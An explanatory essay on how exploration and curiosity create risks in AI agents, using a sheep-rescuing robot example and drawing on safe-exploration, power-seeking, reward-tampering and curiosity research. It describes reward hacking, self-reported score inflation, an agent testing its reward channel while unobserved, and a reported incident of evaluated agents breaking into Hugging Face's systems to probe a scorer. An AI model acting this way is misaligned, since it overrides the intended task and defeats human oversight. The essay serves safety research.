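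### Asking for help

Someone who knows the landscape can give the robot information that would be too dangerous for it to collect. With ten rounds left and *q* at 10 percent, the robot saves 102.4 sheep on average by trying the fork. If a shepherd can tell it whether the fork hides a bomb, the average rises to 112.4. His answer is therefore worth 10 sheep, as many as the known path saves in a round. Michael Cohen goes further in the LessWrong discussion, writing "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or some other trusted party.

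One simple way to help an agent is to rescue it when it gets stuck, for example after a robot arm pushes an object off the table. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognize and avoid such states, and to ask for help if they entered one. People then don't have to watch the training as closely, but the method only works if a person can still repair the damage.

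In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent lets an advisor choose the action whenever it can't be confident that its own next action is safe, and it learns from the advisor's choice. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It chooses among them by Thompson sampling, drawing a new one after a fixed number of steps.

The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action. Suppose the shepherd takes the fork at least 10 percent of the time if it is a safe shortcut, and never if it hides a bomb. As soon as he takes it, the robot knows that there is no bomb. If he stays on the known path 50 times in a row, the robot can be fairly sure that the fork isn't a safe shortcut, because if it were, the chance of this happening would be at most about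 0.5 percent. The robot would learn nothing about the fork from a shepherd who stayed safe by never leaving the known path.

If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows by a factor of 1,000, and the bound on the number of requests for help grows by a factor of only 10. The average loss per step therefore shrinks, and the agent asks for help less often. But the regret bound also grows by a factor of about 2.8 each time the number of hypotheses doubles. The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states.

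Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent for general computable environments that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, the amount it can expect to learn is also finite, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. If its horizon stays bounded, it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

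This is a much weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality. With a shepherd who always takes the known path, Mentee is only guaranteed to reach 10 sheep per round in the long run, though it may do better. The safety applies only to Mentee's exploration, and only if the mentor is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, a mistaken generalization can still lead it into a trap.

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, rewards and traps. The mentor avoided the traps, whose locations it knew, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Those agents explored until they fell into traps, but they had no mentor to help them avoid the traps, so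 the comparison was rather one-sided. A more informative result is that Mentee also collected more reward than its mentor, while deferring to it on only about 7 percent of steps.

A mentor could instead let the agent explore freely and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach when the mentor can recognize every danger in time, because it interferes less with the agent. But they suspect that in complex environments, people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and that a mentor might not recognize the danger if the agent began one.

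The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar. The method assumes that an action that is safe in one state is probably safe in similar states. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. Before taking an action, the agent looks at the states where it asked for help and saw the mentor take that action, and finds the one most similar to its present state. If even that state is too different, it asks again. Otherwise it mostly acts on what it has learned, but occasionally asks at random to check its predictions.

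Even a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per step adds up to about 63 percent over 1,000 steps, so keeping the average danger per step low isn't enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gave an algorithm that makes the total chance of catastrophe approach zero as the time horizon grows, provided that the mentor it asks is safe. Plaut and colleagues build on this to show that the agent's average reward can also approach the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. Their result holds even with infinitely many states, no resets, and irreparable mistakes.

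The agent may have to keep asking questions for a very long time. Over *T* steps, the bounds on both total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent with one dimension would ask on about 3 percent of its first million steps. With ten dimensions, it would ask on about 53 percent, and would need around 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the rate down to 1 percent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

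The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and the researchers say that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. If the robot judges the bomb to be similar to stones the shepherd has already walked over, it won't ask about the bomb. Their model also leaves out learning from serious but nonfatal mistakes. A person may become more careful about food in general after serious food poisoning, but this agent learns only from its mentor's answers.

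## Risks from what exploration finds

Exploration can create risks even when it damages nothing. A designer who checked every plan Tegmark's robot could make before it found the potion and the gun would see none that used either object.

Suppose a shed stands beside the known path and takes a minute to search. The potion would double the robot's speed, and the gun would let it shoot the wolf from a ridge six minutes along the path.

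| What the robot finds in the shed | Minutes until the wolf stops eating | Sheep saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 9 |
| Gun | 7 | 13 |
| Potion | 6 | 14 |
| Both | 4 | 16 |

Searching the shed harms nobody. If it holds either both objects or nothing, the robot should search it when the chance of finding them is above 1/7, because the known path alone saves 10.

Suppose a neighbor's dog lies across the path before the ridge, and the robot normally waits two minutes for it to move. Waiting is the robot's best plan until it has a gun. It can then save two more sheep by shooting the dog, and its score doesn't account for harm to the dog. The goal was just as incomplete before the search, but the omission didn't matter until the robot had the gun.

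### Resources in a formal model

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a world divided into regions. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each region. It values each region's final state separately and chooses the feasible plan with the highest total value. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter, so the potion and the gun both count.

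In this model, extra resources never remove an option, and they have positive value if the best plan the agent could hope for requires them. The main theorem is about a region whose state the agent doesn't care about. If the agent can take resources from that region without a lasting net loss, and those resources allow a better result elsewhere than any plan could achieve without them, then every optimal plan takes something from the region.

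A little concern for the region doesn't change this. Suppose the robot could cut down an orchard, build a bridge with the wood, and save three more sheep than under any plan that leaves the orchard alone. If its score deducts the value of at most two sheep for damage to the orchard, it will cut down the trees, but a deduction of four would protect them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that powerful machines would trade with people or simply ignore them. Their agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. It ignores a region only if the resources there aren't worth the effort of collecting. Richer regions elsewhere don't by themselves make it ignore a poorer one, because it can collect from both.

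These theorems follow almost directly from the assumptions, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. The agent in their model always knows which resources exist and what they do, so it never has to explore, for example by looking in a shed. They describe this as close to omniscience, and say that the model can't show when an agent with limited knowledge would start taking resources. They suggest that such agents may have further instrumental goals, such as acquiring information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

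### Counting options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what the best policies for different goals have in common. The paper defines an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state it is in.

Suppose each place the robot could end up has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the robot is locked in a pen, it can end up in only one place, so its expected reward is 1/2. If it can choose between two places and stay there, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. A third place raises the average to 3/4. Each new option raises the average, but by less than the one before.

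The main argument relies on symmetry rather than on any particular distribution of rewards. Suppose the robot can turn left to reach one field or right to choose between two. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three fields, and in four of them the robot does better by going right. Whenever the left field has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of a field on the right makes turning right the best choice. Turner and colleagues generalize this to larger environments, including some with random events. They also show that when an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any particular state it can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor avoiding the ghosts, even when those functions are unrelated to the usual score.

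"Most" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, not most of the goals that designers would choose. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to choose good goals. They also give an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, although they expect the main conclusions to extend further.

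This definition of power assumes that the agent already has a correct map, which limits what it can explain about curiosity. An unlocked gate adds to the robot's power even if the robot has never noticed it. Finding the gate lets the robot plan to use it but doesn't change the robot's power. The formal work therefore explains why discoveries can be useful for many goals, but the value of looking for them has to be worked out in the separate calculation with belief states.

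### Valuable to have, but worth getting?

Gallow (2024) objects in *Instrumental divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to collect resources on the way to the shop.

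Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires, to see what can be predicted about an agent without knowing its goals. Sia is as likely to like any one possible course of events as any other, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the rest. Given any two acts, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either. With more than two, some acts can be more likely than others to be her favorite, and Gallow finds three such biases. Sia tends to favor acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many simple cases, acts that preserve her desires.

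The last bias appears when Sia can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, offered one per day. Today's prize has only a one in five chance of being her favorite, so she will probably wait. But the same bias favors playing Russian roulette if surviving a round lets her play again and refusing ends the game, so it isn't a preference for safety.

These biases can conflict when an agent decides whether to explore. Opening the shed may give the agent more choices, but it also makes the future harder to predict. An agent with random desires could therefore lean toward opening the shed or leaving it shut, depending on the details of the decision.

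Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about how things happen as well as how they end. For example, she might dislike interrupting a calculation to collect computers, even if they would let her finish it sooner. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model excludes this kind of preference because it assigns value only to final states.

This criticism doesn't apply to the robot in the shed, whose goal is known and whose gun saves sheep, but it weakens the inference from that robot to machines in general. The criticism has its own weakness, because nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Designers mostly want systems that complete tasks, and tools and money help with many tasks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to limits of this sort and consider it an open question how strong convergence arguments are. They note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because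 it may care at least a little about the people who live elsewhere.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty with Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The paper considers two kinds of account from the literature and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis. The sheep game avoids the question by stipulating that the robot maximizes the expected number of sheep. Anyone who applies the argument to an agent with a less clearly defined goal has to say what replaces that number.

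### Flaws in the score

Exploration can also reveal that the score doesn't measure what its designers wanted. Suppose the game counts sheep with a beam of light across the barn door and adds a point each time something breaks the beam. A robot that waves a branch in the doorway can get 60 points a round without saving a sheep.

If each round of exploration has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing the flaw, a robot that explores in 5 rounds out of 100 has about a 5 percent chance of finding it, and one that explores in all 100 has a 63 percent chance. A planner with a good model of the counter might find the flaw without touching the branch, by comparing more plans in advance.

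What the robot does next depends on its goal. The branch is useless to a robot that values living sheep, but it beats every honest plan for a robot that values points or whose training strengthens whatever earns points. Exploration makes both robots more likely to discover the branch. The same search can help testers, because they can fix a flaw that an agent finds in a trial before the agent does real work.

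In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. This behavior required both the flawed scoring and exploration, because the agent had to reach the lagoon by trial and error before the points could reinforce the circling.

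Few experiments vary only exploration, so it is harder to establish whether more exploration makes such behavior more common. The closest evidence comes from tests of more capable learners. Alexander Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents with larger networks, longer training or finer control over their actions often earned more of a flawed reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted. In some cases the change was abrupt. Longer training and finer control let an agent try more things, which fits the argument about search, but they also make it better at carrying out whatever it finds. The results don't separate these two effects.

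*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes *reward hacking*, the kind of flaw seen in CoastRunners, from *wireheading*, in which an agent gains control of its own reward signal. Designers can fix reward hacking by specifying the reward better, for example by counting only sheep that remain in the barn at nightfall. That wouldn't help if the robot could rewire the counter, so preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent doesn't control the signal and can't gain control of it. According to the paper, the problem is newly relevant because developers increasingly have language models evaluate their own work, and sometimes train them on the results. A robot that reports its own sheep count would need little exploration to discover that it can raise its reward by misreporting.

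### Which facts are worth learning

A *causal influence diagram* shows which facts an agent could have a reason to learn, before anyone assigns numbers to them. Here is one for the fork. Square brackets mark the robot's decision and angle brackets mark what it values. An arrow means one thing affects another, and an arrow into the decision means the robot observes that thing before choosing.

```
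Fork ------> View ------> [Path] ------> Arrival time ------> <Sheep saved>
  |                                           ^
  +-------------------------------------------+

Door color ------> Photograph of the barn
```

In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues published a test for diagrams with a single decision:

1. Pick a fact that the decision can't affect.
2. Assume that the agent knows everything else it observes before choosing, as well as what it chooses.
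3. Check whether the fact could still carry information about the part of the agent's score that its choice affects. If not, learning it is worthless whatever the numbers are. If so, there are some numbers for which it is valuable.

The kind of fork passes the test because it affects the arrival time. The door color fails because nothing connects it to the sheep. The view from the rise passes only because the robot doesn't otherwise know where the fork leads. If someone told it, the view would add nothing. The test doesn't measure how much a fact is worth. If the chance of a shortcut is 1 percent and the robot makes only one trip, the fork still passes, but spending a minute to look isn't worthwhile.

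The same test applies to the counter if we add a node for its reading, with arrows into it from the number of sheep saved and from the counter's wiring. A robot that values the reading could have a reason to learn how the wiring works, but a robot that values the sheep and never sees the reading has no reason to.

In a third, less obvious case, the robot values the sheep, sees the reading, and then decides whether to go back for more. A reading of 8 could mean it saved eight sheep, or it saved ten and the counter missed two. Knowing the wiring helps the robot interpret the reading, so the wiring now passes the test. An agent that investigates its scorer may therefore be looking for a way to cheat, or may only want to know how its work is going.

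Diagrams can also show what an agent might have a reason to change. If arrows lead from the robot's decision through the wiring to something the robot values, the robot could benefit from changing the wiring. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a design called *current-RF optimization* that removes one such incentive. The agent judges future events by its current reward function. If that function gives one point per sheep, the agent gains nothing from a plan to rewrite it to give a hundred, because it still evaluates the plan at one point per sheep. The design doesn't stop a robot from feeding the function false information, such as by wheeling cardboard sheep past the sensor.

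### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would deliberately investigate this kind of possibility. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen starts with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera is pointed at the screen, and a program reads the number and gives it to the agent as reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect that number.

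Everything the agent has seen fits at least two hypotheses, because the number on the box and the number the camera records have always been the same. Its reward could depend on either one. To find out which, the agent could put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward jumps to 1, it has learned that the reward depends on the number the camera records, not the number on the box.

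In the sheep game, suppose a camera reads the barn's display and the robot normally earns 10 points a round. Holding up a card with "20" on it takes a minute, which loses one sheep. If the robot's reward follows the camera, the card will earn 10 extra points in every later round. Let *p* be the probability the robot gives to this hypothesis and *N* the number of later rounds. Leaving out any bonus from the test itself, the card is worth trying when

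$$10pN>1$$

With ten later rounds, the robot needs only a 1 percent suspicion for it to investigate. It made the same calculation when it went up the fork, but here the calculation is about its own reward. The robot at the fork already knew it wanted sheep, while a learner that aims at reward has to find out what the reward depends on.

The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the camera hypothesis, plans rationally enough to see the value of a test, and is not so biased toward the intended hypothesis that it never takes the other seriously. The test also has to use few resources compared with what the agent might gain from it.

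Designers might try to teach an agent the right hypothesis about its reward by covering the camera during training and giving no reward for false readings. This rules out the hypothesis that reward depends on what the camera shows. But the correction also reaches the agent through a physical channel, and the hypothesis that reward depends on the last link in that channel, such as a cable, will predict the rewards at least as well as any other.

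A covered camera would lead to a catastrophe only through further steps. An agent that controls its reward would still want to keep that control, and could use more and more energy to protect it against ever smaller risks. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources and leave them no energy for things like growing food. The assumptions are roughly that taking control in this way is physically possible, and that a more capable agent would beat the people who tried to stop it.

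### Replies to the assumptions

Oversight makes the test riskier for the robot. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone sees the card and switches the robot off for good, the robot with ten later rounds needs a suspicion of about 12 percent, instead of 1 percent, before the test is worth running. This deters a robot that is fairly sure the display matters, but it also gives a more suspicious robot a reason to run the test when nobody is looking.

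A short horizon has a similar effect. A robot that optimizes only for the present round has no reason to run the test, but would also never try an unknown fork. Other designs discussed with Cohen involve different trade-offs. A pessimistic agent avoids the test because it might go badly, and an imitator copies people instead of maximizing reward, which may also limit how far it can surpass them.

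*Inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behavior, avoids treating a number on a screen as the goal, but the same behavior can fit several goals. In Tegmark's example, a machine watches a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby. From this alone, it can't tell whether she wanted to save the child, warm up or get some exercise. More observations would help, provided the machine treats them as evidence about her goals and not as another signal to control.

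The most far-reaching reply is that trained systems may not aim at reward at all. Reward strengthens whatever behavior preceded it, so a robot that has saved sheep a million times might end up wanting to save sheep, or just have a habit of running to the pasture. In either case, it wouldn't care what the camera records. A system that learns about its training process only after it has other aims may never adopt reward as one of them.

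This reply limits the argument without refuting it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe agents that plan to get reward, and such agents would run the experiment with the card through ordinary reasoning about the value of information. Whether a particular trained system is such an agent is an empirical question, and the fact that it was trained with reward doesn't settle it.

### The Hugging Face incident

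In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It judged that they seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

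This resembles instrumental curiosity, since an agent that wants to do well in a test can use knowledge of how the test is scored. It also resembles the experiment with the card, because the agents were apparently trying to learn what determined their result. The second resemblance is incomplete, because an agent doesn't necessarily receive its evaluation score as a reward, and asking how a scorer works is very different from taking control of it.

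Several other explanations fit. Training may have rewarded agents for working out how graders behave, leaving a habit that continues where the knowledge has no use. The evaluation was about cybersecurity, so breaking into systems was close to what the agents had been asked to do, and they may have misjudged or ignored where the task ended. Some may have joined because others already had, in which case the 700 participants didn't all decide independently to seek information. Training may also have given agents a taste for solving puzzles, which would look much the same from outside.

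METR's judgment about motive is also an inference from what the agents did and wrote, and such records can be incomplete. The incident is good evidence that agents can make a large and harmful effort to get information about a scorer, but weaker evidence that these agents wanted the information *because* they expected it to improve their results.

A controlled test could separate these explanations better. Researchers could run similar agents in a sealed environment, giving some a full and reliable description of the scorer and telling others that their score is already fixed. Agents with only instrumental curiosity should lose interest in the scorer in both cases, if they believe what they are told and have no other use for the information. If agents keep investigating a scorer that can no longer affect them, their behavior would need a different explanation, such as habit or an interest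 in the puzzle itself.

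## Whether exploration becomes a goal or changes the goal

An agent that is interested in the puzzle itself has intrinsic curiosity, even if its makers only wanted it to do well at a task. A robot that starts out exploring to save the sheep might also develop intrinsic curiosity. Or it might keep its original goal but learn something that leaves it unsure what saving a sheep means.

### Three senses of curiosity

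Nate Soares distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity" in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. It can mean something people enjoy and care about for its own sake, a drive that evolved because it produced useful behavior, or the behavior itself, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense.

Soares expects a capable AI to need to explore, but he objects to concluding that it will therefore value curiosity as people do. He compares this to survival. A robot that a truck has destroyed can't fetch the coffee, so a robot has a reason to reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks, and it can do this without fearing death. Similarly, the sheep robot climbs the rise because this raises the expected number of sheep it rescues from 10 to 10.8, not because it enjoys the view.

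This shows that the inference is invalid, though its conclusion could still be true. Soares suspects the conclusion is false, but allows that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive.

The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that a value-of-information calculation could provide all the practical benefits of a curiosity drive. The hard case is an odd patch of dirt that nobody has any particular reason to dig up. A curious person might dig anyway and find treasure, while a calculation seems to have no basis for recommending it. The supplement answers that human instincts already reflect which kinds of oddity tended to be worth investigating. People get very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, a little curious about discolored ground, and not at all curious about waking up with a hand still attached to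 its wrist. An AI could estimate from past cases how often each kind of oddity turns out to matter. It could then investigate every mysterious squawk but dig up odd patches only when digging takes little effort.

The two kinds of agent differ most once there is little useful left to learn. In another of the supplement's examples, a superintelligence wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make only the best one until the end of time. An agent that valued novelty for its own sake would keep trying new recipes.

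### Whether an agent would give up its curiosity

The supplement describes the pure calculation as the most likely method for a superintelligence, but doesn't claim that every AI will work this way. Language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. An AI rewarded for random exploration early in training might develop instincts about information, though probably not ones that closely resemble human curiosity.

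The supplement also suggests that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. Whether it would depends on the kind of drive. Suppose the sheep robot spends a minute of every round inspecting something new, although it has already learned everything useful about the landscape. As a result, it saves 9 sheep a round instead of 10. If the inspections are only a habit and the robot values nothing but sheep, it would save one more sheep a round by removing the habit. But if it values each discovery as much as two sheep, a round with an inspection is worth 11 sheep to it, compared with 10 for a round without one, so it would keep the drive.

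The supplement's argument about changing goals supports this. In its example, an AI wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. Someone offers to make it happy, and it correctly predicts that its future self would enjoy this. It still refuses, because a happy AI would spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent has no reason to start valuing discovery if it never has, but it has a reason to keep valuing discovery if it already does. The values that training initially produces therefore matter most.

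### How a drive could form

One commenter under Soares's post expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default. The commenter argues that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behavior by planning, but that a system has to become superintelligent first. Curiosity drives are an effective way to get there because they let a learner improve its model and skills when the task provides little reward.

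The philosopher Jennifer Nagel makes a similar case about animals. In *Natural curiosity* (2023), she argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and that it speeds up an animal's adaptation to the world by making knowledge a direct goal. An incurious animal would still learn things while looking for food, but only as a by-product.

Many of her examples show animals seeking information even when it means giving up or delaying something else they want. Rats that had gone without food for 24 hours ignored food in plain view until they had explored the fresh bedding in their cages. Monkeys gave up some of their juice to learn the results of gambles early, although they couldn't use the information, and gave up more when the result was more uncertain. In another experiment, people waiting in a room could pass the time by clicking trick pens. They knew that one group of pens would give an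 electric shock, another wouldn't, and a third was mixed. In four minutes they clicked an average of 4.2 pens from the mixed group, 1.7 safe ones and 1.0 that were certain to shock them.

These choices are hard to explain as instrumental curiosity on the animal's part, though the drive behind them can still be useful. In another experiment, researchers chased rats around an arena with a noisy remote-controlled car. The only way out was hidden beneath a box that the rats had to enter from the top. Rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore escaped within three minutes, while rats from plain cages did not. When the first group explored their toys, they had no way of knowing that they would later need to escape from a car.

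Nagel also compares artificial learners. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received rewards only for winning and penalties for losing. It became better than any human without any curiosity, partly because it found out within a few dozen moves how each game ended. Its successor MuZero could also master chess, but after a million rounds of training it scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an average human player scores about 4,700. By one estimate, a player pressing keys at random would reach the game's first reward only once in 500,000 attempts. Agents that get a bonus for surprise do well at it. Nagel thinks the natural world resembles this game more than chess, because food and mates are rare and an animal often has to do many things right to get them.

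This is good evidence that a drive helps a learner that starts with little knowledge and can't calculate what a discovery will be worth, but weaker evidence about a system that can calculate this. MuZero knew nothing about keys and doors, but a language model that has read about them could infer that the key is worth fetching without ever having opened a door. Nagel's argument explains why evolution would favor a drive, but not why a planner would adopt one. It is relevant to AI mainly because training, like evolution, strengthens whatever worked at the time.

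A drive that helped during training could outlast its usefulness. Suppose the sheep robot always trains in games of ten rounds, where trying the fork right away saves more sheep overall, and its makers then give it a game with only one round. If it explores only for the sake of the sheep and understands the new rules, it will take the known path and save 10. If it still takes the fork, it will save 7.6 on average, and its makers will know that something else drives its exploration. To find out whether this is a habit or a value, they could offer the robot a new way to learn where the fork leads, such as a drone that takes a minute to launch and returns only after the robot has chosen its path. The robot would have a reason to launch the drone if it wanted to know where the fork leads, but not if it only had a habit of turning there.

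Neither Soares nor the commenter offers such an experiment on a trained AI system, so their disagreement is mostly about which analogy to trust.

### Agents that share what they learn

In another comment under Soares's post, the writer Gwern Branwen questions whether individual agents need curiosity at all. The comment also appears on Branwen's website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. According to Branwen, curiosity emerges only when the environment is neither fully predictable nor hopelessly unpredictable, and the agent has a memory and enough time to benefit from what it learns. Much the same conditions made exploration worthwhile in the repeated sheep game.

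Animals meet these conditions partly because they can't copy one another's brains. A kitten has to play to learn to pounce, but a robot cat could start with a copy of a skilled robot cat's network and would need only a few seconds to adjust to its own body.

The same applies to exploration. Suppose two sheep robots play two rounds each in identical landscapes and can share what they find. A robot working alone shouldn't try the fork with two rounds left, because that would lower its expected total from 20 sheep to 19.4. But if one of the pair tries the fork, both can use the result in the second round. Their expected total is then 7.6 + 10 + 2 × 11.8 = 41.2 sheep, compared with 40 if neither explores. With 100 robots, sending one down the fork raises the expected total from 2,000 to 2,177.6.

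The robot that takes the fork doesn't need to be curious. Branwen describes a version of Thompson sampling in which each agent follows a different guess about the world as if it were certain. One robot might be convinced that there is a shortcut and take the fork, and the others would learn from its success or failure. Together such agents explore well, though they may look like the opposite of curious agents. Branwen compares them to "zealous closed-minded fanatics".

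Sharing doesn't remove the need for exploration, but it moves the decision about how many robots to send, and where, from the individual robot to the group or the people who run it. It also makes dangerous experiments more attractive to whoever decides, because a fleet can lose one robot to the bomb and save sheep with the other 99. Branwen adds that even this much exploration may be unnecessary, because recordings of people doing things, including foolish stunts, give machines a huge amount of experience to learn from without repeating it.

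### The hope that a curious machine would preserve humanity

Some people think the result would be good if curiosity became a final value. When Elon Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest way to build an AI is to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". According to NBC San Diego, he preferred this approach to explicitly programming morality into AI, which he said would require judgment calls.

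Musk's hope depends on intrinsic curiosity. The essay *Maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that the most common reason to be interested in truth is that it helps with other goals. An AI with only that reason would study people only while the results were useful, just as Tegmark's robot would stop examining an object once it had ruled out any connection to the sheep.

Soares replies in a footnote that even a real curiosity drive wouldn't protect people, because keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy it. He doesn't develop the point, but Musk's comparison leaves out the AI's other options. A planet with people on it may well be more interesting than the same planet without them, but a powerful AI would be choosing among everything it could do with the planet's matter and energy. Preserving people would have to teach it more than any alternative.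 Its interest in them could also fade as it learned, like the bonus for watching the flickering lamp.

Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that being interesting is different from being well treated. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Similarly, a sheep robot curious about how flocks scatter could learn more by letting the wolf in.

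Musk's idea has some merit, because an AI that found people interesting would have at least some reason to keep them alive, while the titanium-cube AI would have one only if they helped it make cubes. But being kept alive is far from the age of plenty that Musk wants, and choosing curiosity over explicit morality still requires judgment, since someone has to decide what the AI should find interesting. Musk has since sounded less certain. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he wanted to be around to see it even if it wasn't.

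### The tension between learning and keeping a goal

Even if an agent never comes to value discovery for its own sake, its discoveries could still affect its goal. In a 2014 paper, Tegmark described a tension between improving a world model and keeping one's present goals, since an agent with a better model might find that those goals are "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

Tegmark's example is an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it comes to understand human beings completely in scientific terms and discovers that souls do not exist. He asks what the AI would do next, and suggests that a goal such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life might fail in the same way.

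The soul example has more than one answer. If "there are no souls" just means that the number of souls in heaven is zero whatever the AI does, the goal is still well defined, but every action gets the same score, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. If the AI isn't quite certain, it may not change its behavior at all. Suppose it still gives souls a 0.1 percent chance of existing. Its actions affect its score only if souls exist, so it chooses as though they do and goes on filling churches.

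The meaningfulness of life is a harder case. A better model of people might include several things that partly fit the word "meaningfulness", such as pleasure, achievement and attachment to others, but leave unclear which of them the designers meant. The AI then can't tell how well it is achieving its goal, even if it knows all the facts.

Tegmark describes a second way in which learning could undermine a goal. An AI that models the world may come to model itself, understand where its goals came from, and find them banal. He compares this to people who understand that evolution shaped them to reproduce and still choose to use contraception. In his book, he also asks whether you would spend the rest of your life on anthills if you were a robot that ants had built to help them make better ones, and you had reached human intelligence.

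This comparison is less convincing as an example of knowledge changing a final goal. Tegmark explains that people feel loyal to their emotional preferences and not to the goal of their genes, so they never had that goal. A person who uses contraception is still pursuing their own preferences, and the discovery only tells them what originally produced those preferences. Similarly, one commenter under Soares's post says that learning why evolution made people averse to death doesn't make the commenter any more willing to die, even after having a million children. By analogy, training may fail to give an AI system the goal its designers intended, but a system that did acquire that goal wouldn't necessarily drop it after learning where it came from.

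Tegmark's other evidence is that people's goals change as they grow up. Few adults are still motivated by watching *Teletubbies*. But children's bodies and brains change along with their knowledge, so this example doesn't show how much of the change in goals comes from learning about the world.

### Translating a goal into a new model

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* defines an ontological crisis as the crisis an agent goes through when its model of reality changes. An *ontology* is the set of things and states that the model contains. For example, a believer who loses faith in God has to rebuild the preferences that depended on that faith.

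*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave an early formal treatment of the problem. The paper begins with an agent that understands only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, a goal defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent may predict the world better, but its goal is written in terms that its model no longer has.

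His solution is to translate the states of the new model back into those of the old one. He assumes that both models have a finite number of states and that the agent has the same actions and sensors in both.

1. Start with a utility function $U$ that gives a value to each state of the old model.
2. Look for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of the new model to one or more states of the old model, with a probability for each. Look for a second map, written $\phi^{-1}$, that goes the other way.
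3. Choose the maps so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there, and translate the result back.
4. Require the two models to predict similar observations as well.
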